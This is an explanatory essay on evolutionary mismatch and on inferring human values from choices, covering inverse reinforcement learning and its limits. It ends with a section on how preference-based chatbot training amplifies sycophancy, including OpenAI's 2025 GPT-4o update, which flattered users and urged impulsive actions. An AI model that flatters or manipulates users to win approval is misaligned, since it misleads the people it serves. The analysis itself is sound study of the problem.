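An assistant that maximised sweetness would serve the sweet food. One that maximised nourishment would serve the bland food, and one that maximised fitness would serve the porridge, whether or not Anna wanted children. In the old environment, which had no fertility drugs, all three assistants would have served sweet food. An engineer who tested them only there could not have told which objective each one had.

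### Mayflies on asphalt

Some animals are in much the same position as the foragers' descendants. When people suddenly alter an environment, a cue that animals rely on can stop being reliable, and animals that keep responding to it may survive or reproduce less well. The biologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman (2002) call this an evolutionary trap. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in which animals use the cue to choose a habitat.

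Mayflies are a well-documented case. They lay their eggs in water, which they find by looking for horizontally polarised light, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. In nature, a surface that strongly reflects such light is almost always water, but dark, smooth asphalt reflects it too. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies in Hungary were mating above dry roads and laying eggs on them, where the eggs die. In their tests, shiny black plastic attracted the insects, while white or matt surfaces attracted few. A road can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so it can attract mayflies more than real water does.

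This case is stronger than most because the researchers identified the cue and the harm is obvious. To establish that a habitat is an ecological trap, biologists have to show that animals do worse there and that they like it at least as much as the better habitat. Otherwise, the animals may have been crowded out of the better one. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found that few studies had shown both.

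An adult mayfly lives for a few days at most and never sees what happens to its eggs, so it can't learn to avoid roads. Mismatch is harder to demonstrate in humans because people can learn and pass on what they know.

### Trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. According to a popular explanation, people overeat them because manufacturers design them to appeal to our evolved tastes more strongly than any natural food does.

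Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested whether people eat more when their food is ultra-processed. Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital research ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two diets offered similar amounts of calories, fat, carbohydrate and fibre. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

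If people had overeaten because they liked the ultra-processed food more, they would probably have rated it as more pleasant. The average ratings differed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, the trial can't rule out a true difference of up to about 11 points (calculated from the published standard error), so it casts doubt on the popular explanation but doesn't refute it. The evidence against blaming a sweet tooth is stronger, because people ate about 93 grams of sugar a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one. The extra calories came from other carbohydrates and fat.

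Hall and colleagues consider other explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in them had about 85% more calories per gram. Protein may also have mattered. People ate almost the same amount of it on both diets, but it made up a slightly smaller share of the ultra-processed food. If people eat until they have had enough protein, they will eat more when it makes up less of their food. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the extra calories. An appetite for protein is a plausible evolved value, and it could make people overeat food they don't especially like.

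Later trials have tested some of these explanations separately. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two diets that were both almost entirely ultra-processed. The diets were equally palatable and had the same number of calories per gram, but one had textures that take longer to eat. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet, though their body weight didn't differ between the two. Differences in how much they liked the food didn't explain the difference in intake. Perhaps feelings of fullness develop at a pace that suited the food our ancestors had to chew. The mismatch would then be in how people stop eating rather than in what they like, but the trial wasn't designed to test for a mismatch.

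A follow-up to Hall's trial may revive the popular explanation. This Is Tucson, a local news site, reported preliminary results from the follow-up's first 18 participants. They ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet that was especially "hyperpalatable" and energy-dense than on minimally processed food. They ate less when the researchers changed those qualities. But people don't necessarily enjoy "hyperpalatable" food more. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (2026) explains that some researchers measure palatability by asking people, while others calculate it from the amounts of ingredients such as fat and sugar.

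*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the UPDATE trial, in which 55 overweight or obese adults living at home in England had all their meals delivered and spent eight weeks on each of two diets. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2.1% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. So ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight, and what it contains matters too.

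In this trial, people did rate the flavours of the minimally processed food lower. Ten people dropped out while on that diet, and nobody dropped out while on the ultra-processed diet. How much people liked the food may explain part of the difference in weight. On the minimally processed diet, people also became better at resisting a food they craved, and they improved more than on the ultra-processed diet. This suggests that the strength of a craving depends partly on what someone has eaten lately, so it can't be a direct measure of an inherited taste.

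People's tastes may have guided them well on Hall's unprocessed diet. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed 1,680 meals from that trial. People ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet than on the ultra-processed one, but fewer calories, because they chose a lot of fruit and vegetables and left much of the pasta, cream and steak. Foods with very few calories per gram supplied 42% of their vitamins and minerals on the unprocessed diet, compared with 5% on the ultra-processed diet. The best sources of vitamin A on the ultra-processed diet were French toast sticks and pancakes.

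Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people seek out vitamins and minerals, and that this used to limit how many calories they ate because the foods that supplied these nutrients were filling and low in calories. In their account, that limit disappears when pancakes supply the vitamins. Brunstrom and colleagues also found that people ate more calories at meals in which fat and carbohydrate supplied nearly equal amounts of energy. This mixture had been especially rewarding in earlier experiments, and the ultra-processed lunches and dinners came closer to it.

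If they are right, human taste tracks nutrition better than the LessWrong wiki's example of lettuce and cheeseburgers implies. But the original researchers collected the data to answer a different question, and the analysis doesn't show how people could detect vitamins. People also ate 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad, which could just mean they like fruit.

All of these trials are short, and *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) notes that trials in this field have had about 10 to 55 participants. These trials show that changing people's diet can quickly change how much they eat, sometimes with little difference in how much they say they like the food. They can't show that our evolved tastes now reduce fitness, as the mayfly's response to asphalt does, because nobody measured whether the participants went on to have fewer children.

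### Whether contraception is an escape from selection

Contraception has a more obvious effect on how many children people have. Yudkowsky and another AI theorist, Nate Soares, use it as evidence that human behavior has departed from what natural selection favored. In essays from 2022, they argue that when people became clever enough to understand fitness, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness. They were interested in what this implies about training AI, but the claim about humans is itself controversial.

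Sotala replies that fitness was never the target of selection, and is only a measure of how strong selection is. He imagines breeding moths to be paler. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one copy of it and one of the dark variant, and 16 have two copies of the dark variant. He lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore

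5,400 / 120 = 45 and 2,600 / 80 = 32.5.

Sotala was breeding these moths for paleness, and their fitnesses measure how strongly he favoured it. It would be strange to say he was breeding them for fitness. He thinks the same is true when birds determine which moths survive. Industrial soot gave dark moths an advantage, and cleaner air later gave it back to pale ones, so selection had no constant target.

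In Sotala's view, selection gave people many desires, and they still pursue them. A desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to look after it, and some hunter-gatherer societies practise infanticide. People therefore also needed a desire to care for children. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them. He thinks culture has changed how much weight people give to each desire, as it always has, but hasn't replaced the desires.

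A commenter on his essay agrees that people still have the desires they evolved, but thinks it's reasonable to say that selection favours survival and reproduction. A breeder could choose a colour at random and then make sure that moths of that colour reproduce. But in the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive, so survival and reproduction explain the colour, not the other way round.

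The commenter adds that the argument from contraception doesn't require new desires, because the old ones persist but now lead to fewer children. Some desires, such as curiosity or concern for others, can also be satisfied in many ways, so people can act on them in ways that none of their ancestors did. People have always feared disease, but this fear only recently led them to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answers that people in ancient times would have understood that project and might have cheered the doctors on. He accepts that the effects of a desire can change when the environment does, but he rejects the stronger claim that human evolution gives us reason to expect behaviour to change beyond recognition.

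The survey is weak evidence about fitness. If 78% of men and women alike had two children each and the rest had none, the average would be 1.56 children per woman, below the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself. So most people could want children and have them while the population shrank. A low birth rate also doesn't show that people have lost an evolved value, because fitness was never one of their values. Sotala is right that their values have largely survived, but as the commenter points out, this doesn't guarantee the same results as before.

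### Preferences when basic needs are met

David Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that human values became complex only when people could easily satisfy their simple drives. In his account, our ancestors wanted food, fighting and sex. Now that food is abundant, people have elaborate preferences about flavour. Fighting over resources has turned into competition for status, and birth control and pornography have led people to seek more sexual variety. Protecting relatives and friends was once necessary for survival, but now that most of them are safe, people debate how much animals matter. Manheim thinks that people keep optimizing after a drive has served its original function, and that noise largely determines the direction. He therefore expects people to disagree about more things as more of their needs are met.

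The foragers illustrate how this might work. When one food gives 2.6 units and another gives 1, a slight fondness for crunchy food, worth 0.05 units, doesn't change anyone's ranking. If every dish on the menu gives 1 unit, that fondness decides the order, and two people with slightly different fondnesses will disagree. In this example, people's preferences become more complex while their evolved values stay just as simple. "Noise" may be the wrong word for these small fondnesses. If Anna likes lemon icing because she had it on her birthdays, her preference has a cause, but one unrelated to fitness.

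Manheim's critics doubt that people run out of basic desires. One argues that people who have eaten mostly want status, a desire as basic and universal as hunger. Tennis and video games may be accidental ways to win status, but the desire itself is simple, and it is hard to satisfy because only one person can come first. Manheim answers that people can find small niches to excel in, such as being the best left-handed pitcher in a minor baseball league. The critic replies that someone still has to lose in each niche, unless the winner cares about it more than everyone else does.

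Another commenter says that hunter-gatherers also want happiness, meaning and approval, which suggests that human wants were never as simple as Manheim assumes. To test Manheim's claim, we would have to compare how much people's preferences vary in richer and poorer societies, which he does not do.

### Mistakes by a person's own values

Junk food and contraception are both common examples of evolution gone wrong, but they can differ in whether the person is making a mistake by her own values. Suppose Anna cares more about her health than about cake, but is ruining her health by eating too much cake. She is making a mistake by her own values, whether she wrongly believes cake is harmless or can't resist it. Maria uses contraception because she doesn't want children, and she would feel the same after thinking it over. She isn't making a mistake, even though her preference lowers her fitness.

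A preference can also be a mistake without affecting fitness. A seventy-year-old man who smokes and wishes he didn't is acting against his own values, but he will probably have the same number of descendants either way. This kind of mistake doesn't require a new environment either, as Samuelson and Swinkels's example of the steak showed. Addiction can involve a similar conflict, especially when someone wants a drug without liking it.

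The mayfly is a less clear case. On the working definition, its evolved value is a tendency to lay eggs where light is strongly polarised, and a road suits that tendency very well. Laying eggs there lowers its fitness but is consistent with its values, unless we think, as Millikan might, that it is really seeking water.

In Anna's case, we have to decide which of her values count. Cake satisfies one of her evolved values, her taste for sugar. Her concern for health may be partly evolved, since people don't need to learn to dislike pain, and partly acquired from her doctor. Where each value came from doesn't determine which should take priority. That depends on which one Anna cares about more, and she may have to think before she can say.

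An assistant would be helping Anna if it kept cake out of the house at her request. It would badly wrong Maria if it secretly replaced her contraceptive pills with sugar pills, even though this might raise her fitness. But Anna buys cake as regularly as Maria renews her prescription, so an assistant that saw only their purchases would have no obvious way to tell which of them wanted help to stop.

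## Can values be inferred from choices?

An engineer who had only Anna's and Maria's purchases could try to find a reward function that those purchases would maximise. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to use the method to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in a particular setting.

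An assistant with a reward function that scores taste, price and sugar content can rank the products in a shop Anna has never visited, where copying her habits would be little help.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. If every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Other ambiguities are mostly harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged, and so does adding 5 units of reward whenever Anna enters the bakery and subtracting 5 when she leaves, with a small correction if later rewards count for less. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that in a standard model, behaviour alone can't show whether a reward function includes adjustments of this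 last kind, but an assistant would make the same plans for Anna with or without them.

### Choices with random mistakes

People don't always choose what is best for them, so most later methods allow for random mistakes. In the Boltzmann choice model, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a rationality parameter β:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)),

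where U(a) is the expected utility of option a and the sum runs over all the options. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they choose the best option more and more reliably.

Say cake has a utility of 2 for Anna and fruit has a utility of 1. If β is 1, she chooses cake with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73%.

If β is 3, she chooses it about 95% of the time. (Mohlin and Rigos's example of a taste for honesty used the same rule with β equal to 1.)

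An observer has to run this calculation in reverse. If Anna chooses cake with probability p, then

β × (U(cake) − U(fruit)) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If Anna chooses cake on 73 days out of 100, the right-hand side is about 1. Cake might then be better for her by 1 unit with β equal to 1, or by 10 units with β equal to 0.1 if she cares a lot but chooses carelessly. The equation also holds if fruit is better by 1 unit and β is −1, which would mean she tends to choose what she likes less. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies the model to both demonstrations and comparisons, requires β to be zero or more. This is an assumption about people that no record of choices could establish.

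The model also assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose Anna would rather eat fruit, all things considered, but gives in to cake on nine days out of ten because it is on the counter. With β equal to 1, an observer will conclude that she values cake more than fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Watching her for another year will only make the observer more confident. The error won't show up as a poor fit either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a model of this kind can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, but that the fitted reward need not be the agent's own.

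### One set of choices, many possible rewards

An observer who tries to learn people's systematic mistakes and their rewards together can't separate the two from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They give the observer every advantage. It already knows what Anna would do in every possible situation, which they call her policy, π. It then tries to split this policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases and lapses. A pair fits if

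p(R) = π.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits Anna's behavior, because a planner can output her policy π whatever the rewards are. More data can't help, since the observer can already predict everything Anna does.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

| Account of Anna | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else | How she chooses | What an assistant would conclude |
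|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Help her do the same |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Stop her |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing matters to her |

Another account is that the woman cares about her health and sometimes gives in to cake. It also fits her behaviour, but no better than the others.

An assistant also can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Suppose it has to serve Anna cake or fruit, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The largest possible loss is 2 units, for example if it serves fruit worth −1 when she could have had cake worth 1. If the assistant tosses a coin, it can still lose 1 unit on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, its loss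 under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simpler hypotheses don't help

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives Anna's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But we can build each of the three pairs in the table by adding a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.

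The account we would accept must also specify which of Anna's choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment the number came from people's social security numbers, and it seemed to affect their offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. It would also depend on whose judgement we followed, since Americans and Indians in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

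Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for Anna's policy is a million bits long, that an account from the table adds 100 bits, and that an account that marks her mistakes adds 10,000. A common way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so the observer would favour the account from the table over the one that marks her mistakes by a factor of 2^9,900.

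Robson's argument that scoring meals takes fewer instructions than fixing every choice doesn't show that an agent with likings is simpler than one with a fixed rule. If a score for each meal generates all of Anna's choices, the shortest program for the fixed rule will contain the same scores, though they won't function as rewards.

Other measures of simplicity don't work much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent account as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex rules out all three accounts in the table, but we could get around this by using one account for half of Anna's situations and another for the rest. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the right account is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture because nobody has written such an account down. Even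 if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a planner and reward function from the same pair with both signs reversed.

This kind of ambiguity matters for Anna because two accounts of her that predict the same purchases can still recommend different lunches. It would hardly matter in physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either of two theories that always give the same predictions.

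One could fairly object that an anti-rational Anna who always goes for the lowest number simply wants low numbers, which makes her the rational Anna with the signs changed. That works for a complete reversal, but it doesn't help us choose between an Anna who loves cake and an Anna who values her health and can't resist cake, because those two differ in more than sign.

People make such judgements about each other every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to learn the rest.

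The process inside a person may provide information about values that choices alone don't. In another example from the same authors, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may have estimated from the cards that she would win his money. Or she may be in love with him, have judged from his confidence that he would win, and be trying to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but her brain would be working on the cards in the first and on Bob's manner in the second. We could tell the cases apart by looking inside her brain, provided we knew which activity represented which.

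### Evolution as the missing assumption

Knowledge of what human brains evolved to do might supply some of these assumptions. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposes starting with the values that humans share with other mammals. It draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems in mammalian brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. A follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017), divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. A machine would begin with this rough picture and refine it by observing people.

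The benefit they expect is that a machine with a better starting point can learn from fewer examples, and so do less harm while it is learning. Suppose a machine is deciding whether Anna likes cake enough to choose it 73% of the time or is indifferent and chooses it half the time. If it starts out thinking these equally likely, and she does like cake, it will need about 41 choices to become 99% sure. If it knows that mammals usually like sugar and starts out 95% sure, it will need about 15. But if Anna is one of the exceptions, the same knowledge slows it down, and it will need about 63 choices to discover this instead of 38. (These figures are an addition, and assume that evidence builds up at its average rate.)

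*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) continues this work and argues similarly for starting by decomposing human values. The division into three is uneven, though, because Panksepp's systems are fairly specific, while "human cognition" and "cultural evolution" cover almost everything that makes one person's values differ from another's, including Anna's love of honesty.

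Knowing what raised fitness also doesn't directly solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because selection acts on what animals do. An ancestor who valued sweetness and pursued it would have eaten the same fruit, and left as many descendants, as one who followed a fixed rule and valued nothing. To learn which kind of ancestor we had, we need evidence about the mechanism behind the behavior. Berridge's rats, which licked their lips at sugar but wouldn't go and get it, provide some of that evidence, so the neuropsychology in Sarma and Hay's proposal is more useful here than the evolutionary history.

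That neuropsychology may not be reliable enough to build on. Sarma and colleagues call for a systematic effort to replicate its main findings, after projects in several other fields found that many published results could not be replicated. They also note that researchers disagree about how far emotions are innate. Panksepp traced them to ancient brain systems, while the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people mostly construct them through social inference, and that earlier studies of animals and emotions may rest on questionable interpretations. If Barrett is right, a machine that assumes seven inborn systems will start with a wrong model of human emotion.

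Hypotheses about what a tendency evolved for are also often hard to test. The rival explanations for overeating in Hall's trial each have a plausible evolutionary story, and each would lead a machine to infer different values from Anna's second helping. Independent evidence about ancestral diets would help decide between them, but it is often missing.

The most serious difficulty is that an observer needs to know which of a person's choices are mistakes by her own values. Even knowing exactly what every human tendency evolved to do wouldn't reveal this. A machine that treated departures from evolved function as mistakes would count Maria's contraception as a mistake, but not the cake that Anna regrets eating.

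Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more sophisticated version of the proposal, in which apparent biases turn out to be good uses of limited brainpower in ancestral conditions. In theory, this could tell us a lot about the planner. But they say that it seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they consider certainly false. "Evolution's goals" is loose language, but the objection holds. We can calculate how well a rule of thumb worked only if we know which goal to measure it against. If we choose fitness, we have already assumed what people value, which is what we were trying to infer.

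*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) describes values as inputs to the process that generates decisions, and preferences as regularities observed in the results, so it recommends studying the process. In a forum discussion of the agenda, a commenter replies that it is much easier to model humans than to model evolution, and doubts that anyone could predict people better from evolutionary theory alone than from observation alone. The agenda's author answers that we should still observe people, but that there is relevant evidence further back in the process. The commenter is probably right about prediction, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already predicts Anna perfectly, so it doesn't need better predictions.

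### Models of limited and biased choosers

Researchers have continued to look for realistic assumptions about how people choose. One approach, resource-rational analysis, need not refer to ancestral conditions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as including the effort of thinking in the agent's utility function. Suppose Anna takes the first acceptable lunch she sees. Comparing all ten lunches would have found her one that was better by 1 unit, but the effort would have reduced her utility by 2 units, so she chose sensibly. An observer who ignored the effort would wrongly conclude that she likes the first lunch best. However, an observer who can assume any level of effort can explain almost any choice as sensible, so the approach needs an independent measure of effort, such as how long people take to decide.

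*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision-making flaws together. The method gives each candidate combination of preferences and flaws a probability, based on prior assumptions and how well the combination predicts a language model's choices in repeated games. This is better than fixing one account of the flaws in advance, because the estimated preferences then reflect uncertainty about the flaws. However, the method can only account for the kinds of flaw that the researchers included. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows how this can cause errors. It fitted a standard learning model to simulated choices by an agent that reasoned perfectly, and the results indicated the same biases that researchers commonly report in people.

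Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that even a simple bias can be impossible to detect from actions alone. In an example that is not from the paper, Anna chooses between two cafés whose coffee is good on 60% and 20% of visits. She remembers half of the bad cups as good, so she remembers the coffee as good on 80% and 60% of visits. If she learns from experience in the way the proof assumes, her visits will follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone with a perfect memory whose cafés really do serve good coffee at those rates. The proof applies to an observer that sees her visits but never learns how good the coffee was. An assistant that could taste the coffee would have a way to detect the bias.

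Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. If Anna has confirmation bias, the more certain she is that a café is good, the more she discounts a bad cup. If someone secretly served her bad coffee many times in a row, she would give up on the café if she were unbiased, but keep going back if she were biased enough. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on her beliefs, and nobody has proved whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues describe a gentler version that always lets her choose the café but still spoils what she gets there, and she might reasonably object to an assistant that learned her values this way.

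*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that recovering the exact reward can be impossible when imperfectly rational agents interact, and aims instead for a reward that leads to approximately the same behaviour. That may be enough to predict an opponent, but it isn't enough to help Anna, since all three accounts in Armstrong and Mindermann's table reproduce her behaviour perfectly.

### Means, ends and stated reasons

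Even a choice made without mistakes can mislead an observer about what someone values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but would look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them.

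They show that confusing the two even slightly can be disastrous. In their example, with illustrative numbers, an agent takes 100 steps on average to leave a starting state that gives no reward. It then reaches a halfway state with a reward of -1 per step, and from there it can move on to a goal that gives a reward of 100 and sends it back to the start. A round trip earns 99 units in about 102 steps, or just under 1 unit per step. Suppose that an observer noticed how keen people are to reach the halfway state and gave it a reward of 5. An agent trained on that reward would stay there forever, collecting 5 units per step under the observer's reward while losing 1 under the true reward. The observer has again confused a reward function with a value function. Evolution makes this mistake harder to avoid, because selection can turn a means into an end, as with the penalty for thirst in Singh's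 experiment.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that inverse reinforcement learning really recovers preferences, and misses the rewards that helped to produce them. He proposes that an observer should model how a person's values depend on each other. In his account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose that Miriam thinks a vaccine will reduce her chance of flu from 20% to 5%, that flu would cost her 10 units, and that the injection itself costs her 0.5. Then being vaccinated is worth

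−0.5 + (0.20 − 0.05) × 10 = 1 unit

to her. (The example is his, and the numbers are an addition.) An observer who saw only that she got vaccinated might think she likes injections.

This structure lets an observer infer values that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the stranger presumably values his health. Evolutionary knowledge helps most here, since an aversion to pain and injury is one of the safest assumptions about any mammal, and an observer can infer a great deal from it. The observer also has to know what people believe. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he smokes only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless.

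An observer could also ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, imagine training a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Let size and redness each be 1 or 0, and let the learned reward be

a × size + b × redness.

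The comparisons show only that a + b is greater than zero. If a is 0 and b is 1, the robot's learned reward fits every comparison, but the robot will later choose a small red box over a large blue one. If the person says she chose the box because it was large, the method requires the rest of the description to contribute nothing to the preference, which in this simplified case makes b zero. Hwang and colleagues report that using reasons made the learned rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods when features that had occurred together no longer did. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds reasons such as safety and smoothness to people's comparisons of robot behaviour.

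Reasons could help an assistant with Anna and Maria too. If Anna said she bought the cake because it was in front of her and she was tired, and Maria said she renewed her prescription because she didn't want children, the assistant would have grounds for treating them differently. But it would still be assuming that people know their own reasons. People who heard Haidt's story about the brother and sister gave reasons that the story had already ruled out. Anna might likewise say she bought the cake because she had skipped lunch, even if that wasn't why.

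## What happens when AI is trained on preferences as if they were values?

Companies that train chatbots show paid raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better, usually without asking for their reasons. Suppose Anna cancels a visit to her aunt at the last minute, then asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. One answer assures her that she did what was right for her. The other says that her aunt had probably already cooked, and suggests an apology. A rater picks one, and the company records the choice.

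Next, the company usually trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will choose. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes this procedure and objects that it treats every choice alike, whether the rater acted on a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. For example, OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training reduced their judgements to one score.

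### How a small majority becomes a habit

Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options and β equal to 1. Training adjusts the rewards until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If raters pick the flattering answer to Anna's question 60% of the time, the best fit is

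r(flattering) − r(frank) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The company then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards. With no other instruction, the chatbot might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so engineers add a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The training aims to maximise

average reward − λ × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the chatbot's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is what that probability was before this training, and λ is the penalty coefficient. The sum is zero if the chatbot hasn't changed, and grows as it does. The best possible chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

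π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

If λ is 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that used to flatter Anna half the time will now flatter her about 98% of the time.

The table shows how the result depends on the raters and the penalty, for a chatbot that starts at 50%.

| Raters who pick the flattering answer | Share of flattering answers if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.1 |
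|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the chatbot flatters exactly as often as raters prefer it to. If the penalty is weaker, the chatbot flatters almost always, even when raters only slightly prefer flattery.

The 60% could also arise in different ways. Every rater might pick the flattering answer six times out of ten, or six raters in ten might always pick it and the others never. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, but in the second, four people in ten will nearly always get the answer they would have rejected.

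This calculation shows how optimisation can exaggerate a preference, but it doesn't predict how much any particular chatbot will flatter people. Real answers also vary in accuracy, length and clarity, and any of these could outweigh a gap of 0.41. The reward model may not fit the raters' choices exactly, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The starting point matters too, since a chatbot that flattered people only 5% of the time at first would end up doing so 75% of the time. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 is weak only relative to the scale of the rewards, so rescaling the rewards alone would change the result.

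Some companies use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model but, as Smart and colleagues point out, still learns from comparisons. In theory it has the same optimum, so the same calculation applies.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

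OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score things like accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and users' ratings score it 0.41 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, an ideal optimiser that starts out flattering people 50% of the time, with λ equal to 0.1, will end up doing so 17% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight, it will flatter people 63% of the time, even though nobody's opinion of flattery has changed.

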